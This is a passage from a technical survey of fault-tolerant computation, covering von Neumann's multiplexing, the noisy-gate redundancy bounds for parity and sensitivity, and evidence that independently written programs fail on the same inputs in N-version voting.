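If ε rises to 1.07%, the last figure becomes 6.98%, and at 1.1% it is 7.08%. This agrees with von Neumann's finding that ε must be below 1.07%. Above that, the average output is outside the allowed range, so larger bundles do not help. He found 7% to be the most favourable value of Δ. If Δ is much smaller, the gates' failures account for all the allowed error. A much larger Δ lets the executive layer introduce more errors than two restoring layers can correct.

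The 1.07% limit is specific to this arrangement. NAND formulas can work at error rates up to 8.856%, so a design with more restoration between operations should tolerate more noise. But in the bundles that Norman and colleagues modelled, extra restoring layers made the output more reliable when gates rarely failed and less reliable when they failed often. This is consistent with the 8.856% limit, above which the two stable levels no longer exist and each further layer only degrades the signal.

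Below the limit, the remaining risk is chance variation in the share of wrong wires from one operation to the next. At ε = 0.5%, an average of 5.2% of the output wires are wrong, which leaves a margin of 1.8 percentage points below the malfunction level. With 1,000 wires, the standard deviation of this share is about 0.9 points, so a deviation of only two standard deviations causes a malfunction. With 10,000 wires, the standard deviation is 0.28 points, and the margin is more than six standard deviations. Von Neumann put the margin at κ = 0.062√N standard deviations, where N is the number of wires. The chance of exceeding it falls roughly as e^(−κ²/2), and therefore exponentially with N.

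He also gave a shorter formula for the probability of malfunction, numbered (27) in the text:

(6.4/√N) × 10^(−8.6N/10,000).

The table compares the values he printed with those from the shorter formula and those that follow from κ = 0.062√N.

| Wires per bundle | Von Neumann's table | Formula (27) | From κ = 0.062√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.8 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
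| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

A note at this point in Godfrey's modern edition of von Neumann calls formula (27) an error and supplies the figures in the last column. There is a mismatch, but it seems to come from the other formula, κ = 0.062√N. Formula (27) reproduces the printed table fairly well, while the values from κ = 0.062√N differ by a factor of almost five for the largest bundle. Rounding probably explains this, since the two formulas agree if the coefficient is 0.0629 instead of 0.062. The discrepancy changes the required number of wires by only about 3%.

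### A computer and a nervous system

To apply the method, a designer first plans the machine as if its gates were perfect and counts the gate operations, m, in a complete run. If the whole run may fail with probability at most δ, each operation on bundles may fail with probability at most δ/m, because the chance that at least one operation fails is no more than the sum of their individual chances. The designer then finds the required bundle size, N, in the table and replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and each gate with a unit of 3N gates.

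Von Neumann's first example was the computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes. It performs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in 8 hours, so the failure probability per operation can be only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is between the table's values for 10,000 and 20,000 wires, and interpolating between their logarithms gives N of about 14,000. With bundles of that size, individual tubes can fail once in 200 operations.

Multiplexing requires 42,000 gates for each original one. If every tube counts as a gate, the machine grows from 2,500 tubes to about 105 million. Once a machine is that large, a relatively small increase in size makes it much more reliable. Increasing N, the number of wires per bundle, by a quarter, from 14,000 to 17,500, makes errors about 1,600 times rarer.

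His second example was the human nervous system. He raised the usual estimate of 10¹⁰ neurons to 10¹³ components, to allow for nerve endings and other parts that might act independently, and assumed that each operates 10 times a second on average. Serious errors do not seem to occur in an ordinary lifetime, so he asked for 10,000 years between them. Over that time the components perform 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which requires a bundle size N of about 28,000 wires. If the brain's components are already multiplexed, however, there are far fewer logical operations to protect, and N drops to 23,000. Asking for only six months between errors reduces N further, to 19,000. Von Neumann was struck by how little N changed, and concluded that about 20,000 wires would be enough for any demanding task within normal experience.

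Von Neumann considered this impractical for the hardware of his time, but he thought the numbers were not unreasonable for neurons, which are small and plentiful. Shannon estimated that, with a redundancy of 60,000 to 1, a machine with the complexity and speed of a brain could run for a hundred years with about one error. He similarly concluded that something like multiplexing was at least a possible basis for the brain's reliability. His failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ per operation is somewhat lower than the 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the table.

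The feasibility of multiplexing is not evidence that brains use it, and von Neumann advised taking even plausible explanations of nervous activity "with a very large grain of salt". Nerves are bundles of fibres, and some groups of neurons might act as restoring stages. But multiplexing followed a fixed plan borrowed from mathematical logic, while nerves seem to transmit quantities by how often they fire. A signal from the senses to the muscles may also pass through only about ten neurons in sequence, so errors would build up much less than in a computer.

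### Early reactions and later designs

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had helped create the simplified model of neurons on which the lectures drew. In *Neurophysiology*, an October 1957 progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues objected that the solution required better components than von Neumann could expect in brains. In a later talk, *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch said that von Neumann himself was "unhappy with his findings". Von Neumann needed neurons that were too good, and far too many of them, so he asked McCulloch to work on the problem.

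McCulloch came to think that much of the trouble lay in using neurons with only two inputs. He estimated that if such neurons fail once in 200 operations, reducing errors to about one in a million takes three layers of 5,000 neurons each. His colleague Leo Verbeek got the same reliability from 10 neurons per layer by connecting every neuron to every wire of the incoming bundles. This design uses far fewer neurons, but each is much more complicated, and the calculation assumes that each still fails only once in 200 operations.

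Engineers had less reason to pursue the idea. Gell-Mann recalled in a Web of Stories interview that the practical motive disappeared when reliable transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Where engineers still needed redundancy, they could use a simpler method: build three copies of a module and take a majority vote of their outputs. Lyons traced the concept to von Neumann in an early analysis of this "triple-modular redundancy".

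Bundles may not need to be nearly as large as von Neumann's table suggests. With the ordered wiring described above, Cruikshank and Jacobs calculated that 81 wires can hold a value with an error probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ when the basic three-wire gates fail 0.4% of the time. Von Neumann's table lists more than 10,000 wires for that. Much of the difference probably comes from how failure is defined. Von Neumann counts a bundle as failed as soon as more than 7% of its wires are wrong, while Cruikshank and Jacobs count it as failed only when the stored value is lost. Their figure is also for majority gates that preserve a value, which is easier than computing with NAND gates. The ordered wiring does not seem to be the reason, because a randomly shuffled bundle of 81 wires did about as well in simulations at higher error rates.

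In ordinary computer chips, every gate performs both stages. A chip represents on and off as high and low voltages, and a working gate computes its function while pushing a slightly weakened voltage back towards the proper level. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, simulated arithmetic circuits at supply voltages so low that small manufacturing differences prevent many gates from doing this. A defective gate weakens the signal only a little, and the next working gate can restore it. The circuit gives a wrong answer only if a cluster of neighbouring gates is defective. At the lowest voltage they tested, about 80 millivolts, a failure required a cluster of about eight defective gates, so circuit failures were extremely rare even when 1% of the gates were defective.

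These defects are milder than the failures in von Neumann's model, where a gate outputs the opposite of the correct value with no weakness in the signal to reveal the error. The simulations also leave out timing errors and thermal noise, for which McCourt and colleagues propose separate error-correcting codes.

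## How much redundancy reliable computation needs

Multiplexing can protect a machine of any size, but its bundles must widen as the machine grows. More generally, if a function needs L perfect gates, a constant times L log L gates with error rate ε can always compute it with a system error rate of at most δ, provided ε is small enough. Some simple functions need the logarithmic factor. Almost all functions can be computed reliably without it, but most of them are far too complex for anyone to build.

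### What the bounds count

The redundancy for a function is the smallest number of noisy gates that compute it reliably, divided by the smallest number of perfect gates that compute it. It varies between functions, so Pippenger and colleagues take the highest value among all functions that need the same number of perfect gates.

Theorists mostly ask how redundancy grows with L and ignore constant factors. A quantity "of order L log L" stays within fixed multiples of L log L as L increases. Constant factors depend on details of the hardware. For example, a machine can test whether two inputs differ with one XOR gate, if available, or with four NAND gates. Pippenger (1989), in *Invariance of Complexity Measures for Networks with Unreliable Gates*, proposed a failure model in which changing the kinds of gates, the bound on ε or the bound on δ multiplies size and depth by at most a constant,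 as long as reliable computation remains possible.

The bounds also concern functions with a single yes/no answer. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* includes the objection that von Neumann's model is "of dubious value in practice" because a circuit with many output wires will almost always have an error on at least one of them. If ε is 0.5%, the final gates of a circuit with 1,000 outputs all work only 0.7% of the time. Von Neumann dealt with this by leaving each output on a bundle, which helps only if whatever receives the bundle can read it.

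### Why a logarithmic factor is enough

The probability that one multiplexed operation fails falls exponentially with the number of wires per bundle, N. Write it as roughly e^(−cN), where c depends on ε and the design. With L operations, the chance that at least one fails is at most Le^(−cN). To keep this below δ, the designer needs

N ≥ ln(L/δ)/c.

Each original gate becomes 3N gates, so the whole machine has about (3/c) × L ln(L/δ) gates. For a fixed δ, this is of order L log L.

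Von Neumann found that the bundle size hardly varied between tasks because it grows only logarithmically with the number of operations. By his figures for ε = 0.5%, a machine that performs a million operations and is allowed to fail 1% of the time needs bundles of about 8,000 wires, and one that performs a billion operations needs about 11,400.

If the answer has to be on a single wire, a user can pick one at random from the last bundle. In a working bundle at most 7% of the wires are wrong, so in this example the answer is wrong at most 8% of the time.

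Pippenger called von Neumann's case for the L log L bound a heuristic argument. R. L. Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov proved the bound in 1977, 25 years after the lectures. The difficulty is in the shuffle, which von Neumann assumed would keep errors spread at random. In a machine with fixed connections, errors might collect in places where the wrong wires outnumber the correct ones.

A designer can rule this out by choosing connections that work for every pattern of errors. The usual tool is an expander, a sparse network in which any small set of points connects to many different points. Suppose a bundle feeds N voting units, each unit takes the majority of seven wires, and each wire goes to seven units. Suppose also that any small set of wires reaches at least 5.5 times as many units as it has wires. If a small number *a* of the wires are wrong, they have 7*a* connections. These reach at least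 5.5*a* different units, so at most 1.5*a* connections go to units that already have a wrong wire. A unit gives the wrong output only if at least four of its wires are wrong, which takes at least three of these extra connections. So at most 0.5*a* units can give the wrong output, wherever the errors are.

The stage thus halves the old errors and adds some new ones from its own failures. Since the units fail independently, the chance that unusually many fail together falls exponentially with N, as the derivation of the L log L bound requires. For large bundles, almost any random wiring halves the old errors in this way, but building the circuit requires a specific wiring. According to *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (2022), a paper on neural networks that operate on graphs, Pippenger later gave an explicit construction that uses three-input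 majority gates as expanders.

### Why parity needs the logarithm

In a second paper of 1977, Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed that no design could avoid the logarithmic factor for every function. Their example was parity, a function that is on when an odd number of its n inputs are on. The four-NAND circuit that tests whether two inputs differ computes the parity of two inputs, so with perfect gates, a tree of n − 1 such circuits computes the parity of n inputs using 4(n − 1) gates. But misreading any single input reverses the answer.

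In von Neumann's model the inputs are perfect and only gates fail. To show that a circuit can still misread an input, Dobrushin and Ortyukov treated part of each gate's unreliability as errors on its input wires. For example, a gate that repeats its single input with an error rate of 1% behaves exactly like a gate with an error rate of 0.505% at the end of a wire that flips its signal 0.5% of the time. They showed that any gate with up to k inputs can be replaced in this way, if each wire's error rate ω is at most ε/k and the gate's own error rate may depend on the signals it receives. The replacement doesn't change the error rate of the whole circuit.

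Suppose an input enters the circuit through m wires. The probability that all m wires flip is ω^m, and if they do, the circuit receives exactly what it would have received from the opposite input. With n inputs, this happens to about nω^m of them on average, a number that stays small only if m grows in proportion to log n. Each input must therefore enter through about log n wires, so the circuit needs on the order of n log n wires and, since a gate has at most k input wires, on the order of n log n gates.

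The idea is sound, but Pippenger and colleagues found two faulty steps in the 1977 proof. Dobrushin and Ortyukov argued that a reliable circuit rarely misreads exactly one input, and inferred that it rarely misreads any. This does not follow, because misreadings can be so common that there is rarely only one. If a circuit misreads each of 1,000 inputs 0.1% of the time, it misreads exactly one in 37% of runs. If it misreads each input 1% of the time, it usually misreads several, and misreads exactly one in only 0.04% of runs.

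They also seem to have assumed that if an outcome is likely when event A happens and likely when event B happens, it is likely when exactly one of them happens. This is false, because the outcome "both A and B happen" can be likely given either event but is impossible when only one occurs. Pippenger and colleagues doubted that small changes could fix the proof.

Their own proof, published in 1991, keeps the noisy wires and replaces the faulty steps.

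1. Set each input by a fair coin toss, and give all the signals that arrive on the input wires to an ideal observer, who makes no further errors. No circuit can guess the parity better than this observer.

2. The observer's best guess for each input is the majority of its copies. This is wrong with some probability qᵢ, which is at least ω^mᵢ if input i arrives on mᵢ wires.

3. The best guess for the parity is the parity of these guesses, which is wrong when an odd number of them are wrong. If that happens with probability Q, then 1 − 2Q = (1 − 2q₁)(1 − 2q₂)…(1 − 2qₙ).

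4. A reliable circuit needs Q ≤ δ, so the product must be at least 1 − 2δ. For a given total number of wires, the product can be largest when the wires are spread evenly over the inputs. Setting ω to ε/k then gives

total input wires ≥ n × [ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2δ))] / ln(k/ε).

The product in step 3 avoids the first mistake because it accounts for any number of misread inputs. The new proof also covers every δ below 1/2, while the original claim covered only δ below 1/3. Pippenger and colleagues believed it was the first correct proof in print, though they learned after writing it that Péter Gács had found an unpublished one.

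The formula establishes how the required number of gates grows, but it is a very weak guide to how many an actual machine needs. With NAND gates, ε at 0.5% and δ at 10%, it requires an average of 1.5 wires per input for a thousand inputs and 2.7 for a million. Since each gate has two input wires, computing the parity of a million inputs needs at least 1.3 million noisy gates, which is fewer than the 4 million in the tree of perfect gates. The bound exceeds the size of the tree only above about 7 × 10¹⁹ inputs. Multiplexing the same tree takes about 26,000 noisy gates for each original gate, or roughly 100 billion in all. The upper and lower bounds both contain a logarithm, but for a million inputs they differ by a factor of nearly 80,000.

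Unreliable inputs require extra work in noisy decision trees as well as in circuits. A noisy decision tree queries the inputs one at a time, and each answer may be wrong, but the computation is otherwise error-free. Feige, Peleg, Raghavan and Upfal proved that computing the parity of n inputs also takes on the order of n log n queries in this model. Evans and Pippenger (1996), in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*, showed that this holds even when the number of queries is averaged over all inputs, so the bound is not due to just a few hard inputs.

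### Sensitivity

Other functions share parity's weakness to some degree. At a given setting of its inputs, a function is sensitive to an input if flipping that input alone changes the answer. Its sensitivity s is the largest number of inputs to which it is sensitive at any one setting.

Parity has sensitivity n at every setting. The AND function, which is on only when all its inputs are on, also has sensitivity n, but reaches it only at the setting with every input on, where turning any one of them off changes the answer. A majority of 101 inputs has sensitivity 51, since when exactly 51 inputs are on, turning any one of them off changes the answer. A function that uses 10 address inputs to select one of 1,024 data inputs has 1,034 inputs but a sensitivity of only 11, because at any setting the answer can depend only on the address inputs and the selected data input.

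Gál (1991), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved that any function with sensitivity s needs at least on the order of s log s noisy gates. Gál reports in her doctoral dissertation, *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, that Gács, and separately Reischuk and Schmeltz, found independent proofs. Gács and Gál (1994) then published the theorem together under the same title as Gál's 1991 paper. Gál's version also covers block sensitivity, which counts separate groups of inputs where flipping all the inputs in any one group changes the answer.

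Wang (2011), in *Bounds on Reliable Boolean Function Computation with Noisy Gates*, sets out the steps of the Gács and Gál proof. The proof uses a setting of the inputs at which the function is sensitive to s of them. For each of these s inputs, some pattern of failures on its wires makes the circuit behave as if the input had been flipped. If the circuit normally errs with probability at most δ, it gives the wrong answer with probability at least 1 − δ when that pattern occurs. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had considered the case where exactly one such pattern occurs. Gács and Gál considered the case where at least one occurs, and proved that the answer is then wrong with probability at least (1 − √δ)², which is 81% when δ is 1%. A circuit that errs at most 1% of the time can therefore have such a pattern in at most 1%/0.81, or about 1.23%, of its runs. Because the patterns for the s inputs occur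 independently, each can have a probability of only about 1.2%/s, so each sensitive input again needs on the order of log s wires.

Wang notes that the theorem generally applies only to the first step, because later steps can receive their data in a code. A deep machine therefore generally need not read every layer's outputs log n times, which would multiply the extra factors. For example, a machine can carry four values on seven wires, with three extra wires for the parities of different groups of three values. It can then identify and correct any single flipped wire, so a function of the seven wires need not be sensitive to any one of them. The original inputs arrive uncoded, and the circuit must build the code with its own unreliable gates.

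### Functions that avoid the logarithm

Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy than when they are perfect. The share of n-input functions with this property approaches 100% as n grows.

This is compatible with the lower bound because almost all functions need very large circuits. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n inputs and far fewer small circuits, so a typical function needs about 2ⁿ/n gates even when the gates are perfect. Its sensitivity is at most n, so the lower bound is at most of order n log n. For 30 inputs, 2ⁿ/n is about 36 million, while n log₂ n is about 147. Even if a circuit has to read every input many times, the extra gates are a negligible fraction of the total.

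That explains why the lower bound allows designs with little redundancy, but not how one could work. The L log L construction protects every operation as if any failure would ruin the result, but in many large circuits most failures are harmless. Suppose a machine stores a function's answer for every setting of 20 inputs and uses a tree of selectors to find the right one. The first input eliminates half of the answers, the second eliminates half of the rest, and so on. The tree has 1,048,575 selectors, but only 20 of them lie between the correct answer and the output. If those 20 work, later selectors discard any errors the others make.

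The bundles therefore need to be wide enough to protect only 20 operations, rather than a million. The designer can save more gates by varying the width. Half of the selectors are in the first layer and a quarter are in the second, so bundles can be narrow there and widen slowly towards the output, where few selectors remain. The chance of a failure along the 20-step path stays small, and the total number of gates is within a constant factor of the original tree, however many inputs there are. Pippenger's theorem is stronger than this example because it applies to the smallest circuits, which are smaller than the selector tree by a factor of about n.

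The functions that certainly need the logarithm take on the order of n perfect gates and have a sensitivity of order n. Wang points out that these include every non-constant function that depends only on how many of its inputs are on. Parity, AND and majority are examples, and real machines use them constantly. A typical function of 100 inputs, by contrast, needs about 10²⁸ gates, so nobody will ever build a circuit for it. Pippenger's result also covers many specific functions, but a designer who knows nothing special about a function can rely only on the L log L bound. In 2011, Wang listed proving a lower bound that grows faster than n log n for any specific function as an open problem.

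Tang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defect tolerance*, consider the redundancy in von Neumann's model too high for most practical purposes. They study permanent manufacturing defects instead, which a manufacturer can find by testing the chip and bypass with programmable switches. In one of their designs, a cell has three main components, each of which can be either of two types. Giving each component two spares of its own would take six spares. The design needs only four to tolerate any two defects, because the components share the spares and the designer chooses each spare's type to suit the main components' types. Testing von Neumann's gates in advance can't show which outputs to ignore, because the gates fail at random from one operation to the next.

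### The cost in time

Redundancy slows a machine down only if it adds gates to the longest path from input to output. Von Neumann's multiplexing puts two restoring layers after each executive layer, which triples the depth of a machine of any size. Most of the extra hardware works in parallel. Gács (1986) argued that reliable computation with unreliable components must be massively parallel, because information stored anywhere in the machine is liable to decay while the machine works on something else.

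In his 1986 address, Pippenger calculated more precisely how much extra time formulas need when they alternate correcting and computing steps, as von Neumann's triplication does. He used only minority gates, which output the value held by fewer of their three inputs. Let ρ = 1 − ε be the probability that a gate works, and suppose each wire entering it is right with probability ξ.

- In a correcting step, the output is right with probability at least ρ(3ξ² − 2ξ³), which is ρ times the chance that a perfect vote is right.
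- In a computing step, two correct wires can be enough to settle the output, so it is right with probability at least ρξ².

If ρ is 98.4%, a computing step reduces the probability of being right from 95.6% to 90%, and a correcting step restores it to 95.6%. A formula that alternates the two can therefore have any depth. A function that needs depth D with perfect gates needs at most 2D + 1 with unreliable ones, so the computation takes about twice as long. The formula's size still grows exponentially with depth, as in von Neumann's triplication.

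More reliable gates need less frequent correction. When errors are rare, each computing step roughly doubles the error rate, while a correcting step reduces an error rate of p to about ε + 3p², where ε is the probability that a gate fails. The designer can therefore let the error rate grow from about ε to about √ε before correcting it. If gates fail once in a million operations, that is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, so one correcting step for every ten computing steps is enough and the computation takes about 10% longer. The slowdown shrinks only gradually as gates improve, and is still about 5% at one failure in a trillion operations.

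Gates that fail more often need several correcting steps for each computing step, and the number grows without limit as ε approaches 9.55%, where the method stops working. Hajek and Weller credited Pippenger with a limit of 8.415% for three-input gates that may fail less often than their stated rate. The same calculation gives this lower limit if a computing gate needs all three inputs to be right. Pippenger's analysis in the address also allows gates to fail less often than stated, so using minority gates raises the limit for such gates to 9.55%.

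Pippenger conjectured that his method is essentially the best possible for minority gates, both in the error rate it tolerates and in the time it takes, but he could prove only much weaker limits. *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1988) develops the argument that noise makes formulas deeper. The signal weakens at every layer, so a noisy formula needs more layers than a perfect one to carry enough information about all its inputs. The version of this argument in the address shows that some functions take at least 1/(1 + log₃(1 − 2ε)) times as long, and that reliable computation is impossible at an error rate of 1/3 or more. For gates that work 98.4% of the time, this minimum slowdown is 3%, compared with about 100% for his construction.

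Evans and Schulman later narrowed this gap with a sharper measure of signal decay. It replaces 1 − 2ε in the formula with its square, which raises the minimum slowdown for the same gates to about 6%. Hajek and Weller's formulas, which work at error rates of up to 1/6, do not refute the conjecture, because they use XNAND gates and require every gate to fail at exactly the stated rate. Unger (2010) knew of no tighter noise limits for failure models that give an adversary more freedom, and the conjecture still appears to be open.

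## Independent failures and failures with a common cause

All the guarantees so far assume that gates fail independently, that a gate's error rate stays within ε whatever its inputs are, and that the rate does not change over time. Gates can have different error rates without much harm, since most constructions need only an upper limit. Dependent failures do much more harm. If a tenth of each copy's failures strike all the copies at once, voting can reduce errors at most tenfold. Voting makes errors more frequent when they come from questions that most copies get wrong.

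### What the constructions need

Near the end of his lectures, von Neumann called a constant error rate ε "an unrealistic assumption". A NAND gate may fail more often when both its inputs are on than when only one is. Its error rate may also change with its past inputs, with time or with its surroundings, and probably differs from one gate to the next. He did not attempt a full analysis, which would have to find the conditions under which each component works, then the conditions that suit all of them, and then redo the statistics.

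Von Neumann had earlier mentioned a more realistic assumption, which allows failures to depend on one another, and it covers most of these cases. It requires only that each gate fails with probability at most ε in any particular state. Pippenger adopted a version of this in his 1986 address, requiring each gate to work with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the machine's inputs and whichever other gates have failed.

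This condition allows some dependence between failures but preserves the bounds that voting relies on. Two given gates both fail with probability at most ε², because the second fails with probability at most ε even when the first has failed. Likewise, m given gates all fail with probability at most ε^m. If three voters satisfy the condition with ε at 1%, two or more fail together at most 0.03% of the time, about the same as if they were independent.

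Theorists choose their assumption about error rates to suit what they want to prove. Gál, citing Pippenger, recommends assuming only an upper limit on the error rate when proving that a design works, and a fixed, known rate when proving that no design can. A construction that assumes less about its gates is more useful, and an impossibility proof is stronger if it holds even when the designer knows exactly how often each gate fails.

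Gates that break permanently accumulate, so an upper limit on momentary failures does not cover them. Suppose each gate has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each operation and, once broken, always gives the wrong output. After about 10,800 operations, 1.07% of the gates are broken, which is the most that von Neumann's NAND multiplexing can tolerate. At 5 microseconds per operation, the machine reaches this limit in about a twentieth of a second, so it needs repairs as well as redundancy.

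### A cause that several voters share

In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a source. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Suppose three voters each err 1% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each voter's errors come from one shared event, which happens 0.1% of the time and makes every voter wrong. The remaining errors are independent and produce a wrong majority about 0.024% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with independent voters. Adding voters reduces only the part caused by independent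 errors. With five voters, the majority is wrong 0.101% of the time, and no number of voters can bring the error rate below 0.1%.

Pippenger's condition excludes this case. If two of the three voters have failed, the shared event has probably happened, so the third also fails with probability about 93%. To satisfy the condition, ε would have to be at least about 93%, even though each voter errs only 1% of the time.

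Rare shared events matter more in a large machine. Von Neumann's vacuum-tube computer performs 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in 8 hours. If a drop in voltage spoils an entire bundle once in a trillion operations, this will happen about 14 times in that period, however many wires the bundles have.

If nothing is known about how the errors depend on each other, a majority vote among three voters, each with a 1% error rate, can be wrong anywhere from 0% to 1.5% of the time. The rate is zero if no two voters ever err together. If errors always come in pairs, it is 1.5%, because the three voters together make an average of three errors per hundred questions and two are enough to make the majority wrong.

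### Questions that most voters get wrong

Voters can also err together because some questions are harder than others. Software engineers studied this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The idea came from redundant hardware. But hardware copies fail mainly because they wear out, each at a different time, while a program fails because of a design mistake that was there from the start.

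Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. On any particular input, programs picked at random fail independently of one another, each with probability θ(x). The majority of three programs is then wrong on x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, and the overall error rate is the average of this probability over the inputs the system receives.

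Programs written by people who never speak to each other may fail independently on each question, but usually not across all questions. If θ is the probability that a program fails on a given question, two programs fail together with a probability equal to the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every question is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the other coin too.

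The table compares several ways in which voters can err. In every case, a single voter errs 1% of the time on average.

| How the errors arise | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every question | 0.03% | 0.001% | under 0.000001% | 0% |
| One-tenth from a shared event | 0.12% | 0.101% | 0.100% | 0.1% |
| 5% of questions, each missed 20% of the time | 0.52% | 0.29% | 0.06% | 0% |
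| 1% of questions, always missed | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% of questions, each missed 80% of the time | 1.12% | 1.18% | 1.24% | 1.25% |

If voters always fail on the same 1% of questions, every vote on those questions is unanimous and wrong, so voting doesn't change the error rate. If they instead fail independently 80% of the time on the same 1.25% of questions, a single voter sometimes gets one of these questions right by luck, but a majority does so less often. A majority of three is wrong on 89.6% of them, which raises the overall error rate from 1% to 1.12%.

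With very many voters, the error rate approaches the share of questions that more than half of the population gets wrong, plus half the share on which the population is evenly split. An average error rate below 50% does not guarantee that voting helps, as the last row of the table shows. Voting never raises the average error rate if at most half of the population is wrong on every question. If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, there can be a best number of voters. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the error rate is lowest with seven programs and rises slightly with more. Extra programs keep reducing errors on the questions that most programs answer correctly, but few of those errors soon remain, while errors on the other questions keep increasing.

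Assuming that programs fail independently gives estimates of reliability that are much too optimistic. Eckhardt and Lee considered a distribution that they thought realistic, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. On average, a single program fails on about 1 in 5,000 inputs. A vote among five programs fails about 90 times less often than a single program, while the independence formula predicts that it fails more than two million times less often. They calculated that it takes 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the five that the formula predicts.

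An error that recurs whenever the same question comes up is a systematic error. Asking again can correct an error caused by a drop in voltage, because the drop will probably have passed by then, but it can't correct a systematic error in a program. A second program helps only if it tends to fail on different questions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

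### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

When Eckhardt and Lee wrote, little evidence existed on how θ varies in practice. John Knight and Nancy Leveson supplied some by testing independence directly. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with each other. They produced 27 programs, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine.

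Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from every program and hidden some of the dependence between their failures. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Each program produced 241 yes/no results per input, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

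Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), an analysis on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

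The failures of some programs overlapped almost completely. One program from Virginia failed on only 71 inputs, and two from Irvine each failed on all 71. A vote among these three would have been wrong at least as often as the Virginia program alone. Another pair, with one program from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

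Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so they went wrong in borderline cases. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs on which the second failed.

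Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that unusual mistakes may be easier to catch in testing, so that the common ones remain.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest objections came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They conjectured that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

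Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that nobody had tested independence in that experiment. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own data, some faults that led to joint failures were in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They also pointed out that their programs had lower failure rates than the programs in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group that reported failure rates.

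The best answer to the charge of poor method came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the programmers followed a method close to the one Avizienis preferred, and one of his former students was in the group that analysed the results. That group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A more careful process may well reduce the number of shared faults, but the critics had no data showing that it makes the remaining failures independent.

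Both sides could agree that voting had reduced errors. In the original experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed on about one input per million instead of about 40. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and Leveson suggested using more programs and estimating the benefit with Eckhardt and Lee's model, and never claimed that diverse programs were useless. They objected to relying on the method where failure could kill people, as in airliners, whose critical systems are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours.

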